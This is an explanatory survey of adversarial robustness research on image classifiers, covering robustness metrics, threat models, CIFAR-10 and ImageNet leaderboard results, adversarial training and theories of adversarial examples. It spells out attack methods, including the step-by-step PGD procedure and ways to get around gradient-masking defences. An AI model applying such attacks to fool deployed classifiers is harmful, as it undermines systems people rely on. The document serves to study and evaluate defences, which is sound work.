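# What robustness research shows about the strengths and limits of current AI systems

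## What robustness means and how it is measured

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing well when its inputs or surroundings change. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that international standards for AI quality use nearly the same words but add "under any circumstances". No system could literally meet that requirement. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2024), who summarised some 370 papers for *A.I. Robustness*, found that different branches of the field also use the word differently. Researchers therefore test narrower claims, such as that a particular system keeps a minimum accuracy under one kind of change up to a set size. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence for one such claim does not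 carry over to other kinds of change. For example, a network that handles noisy photographs well may still fail on foggy ones.

### A function fitted to examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. One standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which a network must sort into ten classes, including cats, dogs, trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph enters the network as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (a red, green and blue value for each of 1,024 pixels). The network produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the network, computes how far the scores are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many thousands of times.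 The procedure doesn't specify which features to use, such as ears or wheels. It produces one function, out of a great many possible ones, that fits the examples.

To check the result, developers hold back some photographs at random and count how many the network gets right. These photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, with the same mix of cameras, lighting and subjects. Statisticians call such a source a distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test score as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from that distribution.

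The researchers trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, changing only the random numbers used at the start. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

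Tests of the photograph sorter can measure how often it is right on photographs like those in its training set, whether it is still right on the worst photograph within a small distance of a given one, and how often it is right after conditions change, such as when someone buys a new camera.

### Average accuracy, and accuracy on the worst nearby input

The ordinary score has the name clean accuracy. Write f(x) for the network's answer on photograph x, and y for the correct label. Over n unaltered test photographs,

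clean accuracy = (number of photographs with f(x) = y) / n.

The worst-case question needs a measure of distance. A perturbation δ is a change to the input: here, a list of 3,072 small numbers to add to the photograph. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways:

- the largest change to any single pixel value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
- the total or Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

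The public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) limits changes to CIFAR-10 images either to 8/255 for each value or to a Euclidean length of 0.5 for the whole change. Digital photographs usually store each value in 256 steps, so 8/255 means eight steps, about 3% of the full range. The two limits permit different changes. Shifting every value by eight steps gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Shifting a single value by half its range gives a length of exactly 0.5, which the Euclidean limit allows, but that shift is about sixteen times the per-value limit.

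A size limit is one part of a threat model, the stated rules of an attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that these rules must specify the attacker's goal (any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer), what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. In a "white-box" test the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. In a "black-box" test the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such rules, a claim of robustness would be either impossible to refute by experiment or refuted by any experiment, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

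Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network gets right whatever allowed perturbation anyone applies. For a size limit ε,

robust accuracy = (number of photographs with f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n.

Leaving the photograph alone counts as an allowed perturbation (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) analyses an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 limit. Every test photograph it classified correctly could be altered within the eight-step limit so that the network misclassified it. The most robust CIFAR-10 network compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same limit, although its clean accuracy is slightly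 lower than the first network's, at 93.6%.

Robust accuracy measures the worst case around each photograph, but then averages the results over all photographs. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a figure of 90% doesn't show which photographs are easiest to attack, or how small a change is enough to make an attack on them succeed.

The distances themselves are also open to fair criticism. A slight rotation or change in brightness alters many pixels by a lot, so it falls outside both limits even though the image still shows a cat. Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well, but defend them as a minimum test. They argue that a network that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although passing guarantees nothing beyond the stated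 limit.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can compute robust accuracy by testing every allowed change to a photograph. Each of the 3,072 values can move up to eight steps up or down, so it has up to 17 settings, and each photograph has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Researchers instead run attacks, which search for a version that the network gets wrong, usually by following the slope of the network's error.

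If the search finds an adversarial example (an input altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong), the network is not robust on that photograph. If the search finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search was too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as successes, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences (methods for making networks robust) from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on an effect that made the usual attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein later built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), it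 lowered the reported robust accuracy in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

This led to two practices. The first is the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider it the most important part of any evaluation. The second is testing the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying a defence so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then running the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defence was not evidence of robustness.

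A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about the network's output over a whole set of inputs, for instance that f(x + δ) = y for every δ up to the limit. The methods that produce certificates analyze all the permitted versions of a photograph at once instead of testing them one by one. Every certified photograph is robust, but some uncertified ones may be too, so the number of certified photographs is a lower bound on the number of robust ones.

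Suppose a network classifies 94 out of 100 test photographs correctly, an attack breaks 40 of those, and a certificate covers 30 of the remaining 54. Its clean accuracy is 94%. Its true robust accuracy on these photographs is between 30% and 54%, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow the range. Croce and colleagues left certified figures off the leaderboard because they found them often much too low, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind. Certificates also usually cover specific photographs in a test set, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this proves nothing about new photographs.

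### When the conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a network was trained on and those of its use. In symbols, P_train ≠ P_test, where each P is a distribution over pairs of photographs and labels. The accuracy that matters is then

accuracy under P_test = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from P_test.

Robustness to distribution shift is also measured as average performance, on photographs drawn from a different distribution than the training set, without searching for the worst case. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats each distribution as a mixture of sources. If half the training photographs came from camera A and half from camera B, the distribution can shift because B now supplies nine tenths of them, or because they all come from a camera C that was absent from training.

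*WILDS* collects ten such cases from practice. In one, a network sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras by species. On a scale from 0 to 100 that weights every species equally, it scored 47.0 on new photographs from cameras used in training and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. In another, a network trained to detect tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on slides from hospitals used in training and 70.3% of the time on slides from a new hospital, though the results varied by about six points between training runs.

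Such gaps are hard to interpret because the new photographs may simply be more difficult. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting heads of wheat, which is harder for any network where the crop grows more densely, wherever its training data came from. They therefore keep the test photographs fixed and vary the training data. A network trained without photographs from the test regions scored 49.6% there, and one whose training set included some scored 63.3%. The 13.7-point difference is a fair estimate of how much the shift itself lowers the score. For the tumour slides they used the simpler comparison, so part of that drop could reflect harder slides.

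These results are for the standard networks of 2020, and the collection is not a random sample of shifts. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that caused large drops in accuracy and left out others, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places, where accuracy barely changed. Whether a given change of conditions lowers accuracy therefore has to be measured each time.

A milder test falls between changed conditions and deliberate attack. Researchers add noise, blur, fog or pixelation to ordinary photographs and report the average accuracy over all types and strengths of change. RobustBench also ranks networks by this average. The changes are often much more visible than an attacker's, but researchers don't choose them to cause mistakes.

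### Whether the stated confidence can be believed

A network that is sometimes wrong is much more useful if its errors come with low confidence, because a doctor or another sensor can then take over. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. For perfect calibration the same has to hold at every level p:

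probability(the answer is right, given confidence p) = p.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose the photograph sorter gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first group has an accuracy of 0.8, so its gap is 0.1. The second has an accuracy of 0.6, so its gap is 0. The groups contain 60% and 40% of the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

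Calibration errors occur in both directions. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident, while Croce and colleagues found that networks built to withstand attacks were markedly underconfident. Calibration, like accuracy, also depends on the data distribution on which it is measured. D'Amour and colleagues trained a network for diagnosing eye disease several times with different random starts. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of retinal camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type, new to both. Good calibration on the old cameras therefore did not guarantee good calibration on the new one.

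### Worst cases that no adversary has chosen

Most scientists and engineers don't face attackers, but noisy sensors, rare events and equipment changes can still produce inputs on which a network fails. Carlini and colleagues explain why ordinary testing can miss such inputs. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. A 50% chance would take roughly 700 million tests. Yet a camera that feeds a network thirty frames a second produces a billion frames in a little over a year.

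Such users can use attacks to search for failures. If a determined attacker with full knowledge of the network cannot cause a failure within some set of changes, random noise from the same set is very unlikely to cause one. New equipment poses a different problem because a new camera, unlike noise, alters every photograph in much the same way. A mistake that was rare with the old camera can therefore become common.

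Worst-case testing finds failures but doesn't show how likely they are. An attack may find a perturbation so unusual that no sensor would produce it in the system's lifetime. Wang and colleagues cite a proposal by Huang and others that, when resources are limited, engineers should test robustness to the changes their own application will encounter, such as rotation, scaling, cropping and tilting, rather than to arbitrary pixel changes. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues accept that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm.

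## Image classifiers under tiny deliberate changes

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make leading image classifiers give wrong answers with high confidence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recounts that these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also fooled networks with other designs and other training data, which pointed to a general weakness rather than a fault in one program. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore offers limited protection, because an attacker can build adversarial examples on their own network and send them to the target.

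A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues traced the weakness to the way networks add up many small contributions. Researchers have since proposed other causes, which the next section compares, but this explanation is still the easiest way to see how an attack works.

### How small changes add up

Take the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by a weight and adds up the results:

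s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂.

Suppose that a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Adding a perturbation δ to the photograph changes the score by w·δ. If no single value may change by more than ε, the most harmful thing to do to a cat photograph is to lower every value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each value then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, so

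worst-case shift = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If every weight has size 0.01, the sum in brackets is 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) the worst-case shift is about 0.96. This shift lowers a cat photograph's score from 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier labels it a dog. An ε slightly above 4/255 would have been enough to change the label.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by the same 8/255. Most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is

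ε √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₀₇₂²) ≈ 0.017,

so the score usually stays between about 0.48 and 0.52. The two perturbations have exactly the same size, whether by largest change or by Euclidean length, but one moves the score 55 times as far as the other typically does. By a standard bound on sums of coin tosses, the chance that random signs produce even half of the worst-case shift is less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁶. No amount of testing with random noise would find it.

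If the weights are all the same size, the ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, which gives a ratio of 388.

### Projected gradient descent

Over a small enough range, a real network behaves almost like a weighted sum. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A program can compute how fast L rises as each pixel value rises. These 3,072 slopes form the gradient, written ∇L, and correspond to the weights in the example above. The calculation is nearly the same as in training, except that the program now adjusts the photograph instead of the network.

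Goodfellow's attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full permitted size:

attacked photograph = x + ε sign(∇L).

This assumes that the slopes stay the same over the whole step. In a network they change along the way, and the method often misses adversarial examples that exist. Aleksander Madry and colleagues therefore proposed many short steps. Their attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, works as follows:

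1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the slopes of the loss at the current version of the photograph.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from a new random point. The photograph counts as broken if any of the runs ends in a wrong answer.

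Ignoring the 0-to-1 limit, one round of steps 2 to 4 is δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇L), −ε, ε). Suppose that, for one pixel value, ε is eight intensity steps, α is two and the random start is +3. Then δ goes to +5, to +7 and then to +9, which the projection cuts to +8. If the slope later changes sign, δ falls to +6.

Durgule ran 20 rounds with three restarts against small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and the loss levelled off before the twentieth round. Madry and colleagues had found that different random starts ended at similarly high losses, which they took as a sign that PGD comes close to the worst case any gradient-based attack can find. This is a reasonable argument for an ordinary network, but it depends on the gradients being informative, and many later defences made them uninformative.

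### Training on attacked photographs

Madry and colleagues also turned the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

For the cat-and-dog classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The worst version of a cat photograph scores w·x − ε(|w₁| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|), so the photograph is robust exactly when its ordinary score is above 0.96. Training can make the photograph robust by raising its score, or by shrinking weights that add little to the score but still let an attacker lower it.

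Networks have no such formula, so developers approximate the maximum with PGD. For each batch of photographs, the program attacks the current network, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. This changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs new attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per update as ordinary training.

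Adversarial training works to a degree. On the RobustBench leaderboard, Madry's 2018 network correctly classifies 87.14% of unaltered images and 44.04% of images attacked within the 8/255 limit. An ordinary network classifies 0% of the attacked images correctly.

Training on one-step attacks saves money, but it can leave a network with no robustness to other attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports this failure in a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. One-step training gave a robust accuracy of 61.58% with a limit of 4/255. With a limit of 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.89% but robust accuracy was 0.00%, because the network had learned to withstand only the one-step attack. Adding noise to the attack's starting point raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 41.65%.

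Researchers are still working on this failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a low-compute training method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the method reached 50.45% accuracy under strong attacks on a small network. Under a second set of strong attacks, it came within 0.1 points of full multi-step training. Low-compute training can now roughly match multi-step training on small networks, although both remain far below the accuracy of the best large networks.

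### Why so many defences failed

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so researchers have looked hard for alternatives. Many of these add an operation before or inside the network, and many seemed to do very well against PGD.

A defence might round each pixel value to one of 16 levels, 17 steps apart, before the network receives it. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, because a change of eight steps can push about half of the pixel values over a rounding boundary in whichever direction the attacker prefers, and each of those rounded values then changes by 17 steps.

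An attacker can get around this defence by computing the slopes as though the rounding weren't there, then checking the altered photograph with the rounding in place. Defences that add randomness have a similar weakness, because an attacker can average the slopes over many random draws. Anish Athalye and colleagues named the general effect "obfuscated gradients" in their 2018 study of nine defences.

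The field was slow to learn from this. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues examined 13 more defences, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. In *Deep Learning*, a talk about the work, Carlini says that all 13 broke, with robust accuracy falling to roughly 0%. He also quotes a complaint that the paper contained no new technique, since most of the defences fell to known methods or to PGD with better settings. The tools that broke most of these defences were therefore already public when their designers tested them. Carlini does credit researchers with now always releasing their code and at least attempting adaptive attacks.

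AutoAttack combines four attacks and leaves nothing to tune, so designers can't weaken the test by accident. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different measures of error. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the network's classification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so a defence can't stop it by flattening the slopes.

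Measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. For one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, robust accuracy was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues mention a typical gap of only about one point between their own 40-step version of PGD and AutoAttack, so it is hard to guess in advance how far off a PGD result will be.

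A fixed set of attacks isn't tailored to each defence. RobustBench deals with this partly by restricting entry. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimization for each photograph, because defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. Three entries, each of which adds a component to an adversarially trained network, show why this column is necessary.

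| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (2024) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on a different network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but a better attack removed the whole gain each time. In the last case, part of that attack was to try adversarial examples for the original network on the modified one. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network is the one in the first row, so 73.10% is the better estimate.

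### Where robust accuracy stands

As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was still the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. These entries show the route from 2018:

| CIFAR-10 network, limit 8/255 | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
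| Entry from 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Entry from 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the progress came from training on more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, and the highest-ranked entry that lists no additional images, real or generated, has a robust accuracy of 58.09%. The entries above it mostly use pictures from image generators trained on CIFAR-10.

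The record has not changed in two years, probably partly because the methods have stalled and partly because researchers have lost interest in CIFAR-10's 32-pixel photographs. Leaderboards list only the networks people submit, and Bunzel's comparison from July 2026 includes no CIFAR-10 network newer than 2024.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the task. In the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, the best CIFAR-10 network reaches 84.97% under a Euclidean limit of 0.5 instead of the 8/255 limit. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size but a hundred classes, the best figure at 8/255 is 42.66%.

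ImageNet has a thousand classes, and researchers usually test classifiers on it at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The best network in the same list has a robust accuracy of 59.68%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a much stronger network that is not in the list. It has a billion weights, was trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web, and reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

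They could do this because they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, and switched to larger pictures and stronger attacks only for a short final stage. Training took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best network, and they estimate that the usual procedure would have taken about 250 times as much. Variety in the data helped even without longer training. When they replaced ImageNet with a larger and more varied collection and kept the same number of training steps, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 54.7% to 56.1%.

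The most robust network classifies 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. The gap in the table above is only about one point because the ordinary network there, with an accuracy of 94.78%, is fairly small and no longer near the state of the art.

A fairer comparison is between networks of the same or a similar design. Comparing 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones this way, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 on CIFAR-100 when counting only exact design matches. These figures may understate the loss, since many of the robust networks had extra training data that the ordinary ones lacked.

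Some designs offer a better tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Its robust accuracy is four points lower than the top entry's, and its clean accuracy is one and a half points higher. It is probably the more sensible choice of the two for most users who don't face attackers.

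### How far more computation can go

If more data and larger networks helped this much, perhaps more of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this idea by training networks of eight sizes, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. (This α is unrelated to the step size in PGD.) The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited number of weights and training images. Lower-quality generated images make B and E larger. The formula also predicted the losses well for two image generators that were not used in the fit.

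The fit implied that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation as the previous record holder to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then trained the 73.71% network with more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

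The long-range prediction is less encouraging. Even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching the researchers' estimate of human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the budget of their best network. They calculate that this would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The prediction extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks on one dataset, so it shouldn't count as a forecast of what better methods could do. But it is good evidence that running the present method on more chips won't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off on ImageNet, but they tested a far smaller range.

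Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling came from the test itself. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these photographs and then the originals, and did 25% worse on the attacked versions. In some of those, the object had become unrecognisable. Others now in effect showed a different object, and most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures "invalid", meaning that the original label no longer fitted.

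If people classified the other 7,371 pictures perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

I would put more weight on the invalid pictures than on the match between the two 90% figures. Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures. The comparison is also uneven, because the attack searched for pictures that fool the network, and a search for pictures that fool people might find more of them. Still, the study establishes that part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is a fault in the test. Most of the gap remains, since by these figures the human viewers were right on about 64% of the pictures misclassified by the network.

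### Whether the size limit is realistic

Few real attackers have to keep every pixel within eight steps of the original. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or paste text over it, and someone tampering with a road sign has to work with stickers and changing light. On this view, researchers have spent a decade defending against an attack that hardly anyone would use. The limit is also a poor stand-in for human perception, because it rules out harmless rotations and permits some changes that turn one object into another, as the invalid pictures show.

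There is also evidence that adversarial training can make networks less accurate when images change in other ways, such as through fog. Croce and colleagues report results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy fog added. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks with adversarial training managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, however. Across all the types of noise, blur and weather in the same collection, the ordinary network averages 73.46% accuracy. One network with adversarial training and no extra data averages 76.78%, although its clean accuracy is more than nine points lower. Some of the protection also carries over to other attacks. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against changes with a limit per pixel value. Against changes with a Euclidean limit, its robust accuracy was 70.4%,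 about 14 points better than the best earlier network trained in the same way. RobustBench also mentions benefits unrelated to attackers, such as networks that adapt better to new tasks or are easier to interpret.

Carlini and colleagues defend the size limit as a minimum test, which seems right to me when a classifier fails it. An ordinary classifier with a robust accuracy of 0% has a real defect, whether or not anyone exploits it. But a high score means much less outside the conditions of the test. The networks that do best on noise, blur and weather were trained to handle those changes. The best of them averages 92.78%, compared with 82.82% for the best network in that ranking with adversarial training against per-pixel limits. Carlini's talk ends with similar advice, which is to make a network more robust by training it on more data and on the kind of change that matters to the user.

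## Why tiny changes fool image classifiers

Thousands of small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's score, but only if training has produced weights that respond to them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training produces such weights. Each has some experimental support, and some are compatible with each other.

### What near-linear behaviour leaves unexplained

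Salvatore and colleagues, in their review of earlier theories, count the advantage of PGD over single-step attacks as evidence against the near-linear explanation. They also cite an alternative from Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, who argue that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the photographs. If some combination of pixels hardly varies in real photographs, tilting in that direction does not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but a small push in the same direction crosses the boundary.

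Adversarial training also counts against the near-linear explanation. It makes networks far more robust without reducing the number of pixels, so high dimension alone can't make a network fragile. It is still unclear why ordinary training tends to produce fragile weights.

### Useful cues that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that fragile weights help the network get ordinary photographs right. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is

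- useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero
- robustly useful if the average of the worst case, min over δ of y·f(x + δ), is still at least zero.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful: it helps on ordinary photographs, and an attacker can turn it against the network. Their main experiment tests whether real photographs contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
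2. Alter each training photograph very slightly, so that this network assigns it to the next class on the list. A cat becomes a "deer" and a deer becomes a "dog".
3. Relabel the photograph with that new class. To a person, the whole collection now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on this collection alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that had learned only what people see would have called ordinary cats deer and scored close to 0%. In a second version, where each photograph was given a random new class, accuracy was 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that networks use to recognize real deer and dogs.

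This also helps explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether faint visible cues in the perturbations could explain these results. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label version, it scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs, so visible cues explain at least part of that result. After training on the fixed-label version, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so visible cues do not appear to explain the result of this stronger experiment.

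A different objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an attack that fools one network while keeping ten others correct. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the "bugs" would not remove the ones that do.

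The balance between the two kinds depends on the size of the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, checked how strongly each adversarial example affected four more copies of the network, trained from different random starts. If an example counts as a bug when the copies barely reacted to it, bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At the usual limit of 8/255, PGD therefore relies almost entirely on weaknesses that the copies share. Crawford and colleagues assume that these weaknesses come from the photographs, but they could also come from the design and training method, which the copies have in common.

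Training method does seem to matter. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy of normal pictures under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, but it shows that the features in the original experiment were "useful" only in a narrow sense.

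Later evidence gives less support to the claim that the data alone make networks fragile. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set containing only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that ordinary training on it gave some robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. They found that the new network still learned fragile features from the supposedly robust images.

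One possible reason is that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

If fragile cues help on ordinary photographs, a network that gives them up should become less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for a toy problem. Each input has a label y of +1 (cat) or −1 (dog), one strong cue and d weak cues:

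- x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95, and −y otherwise
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

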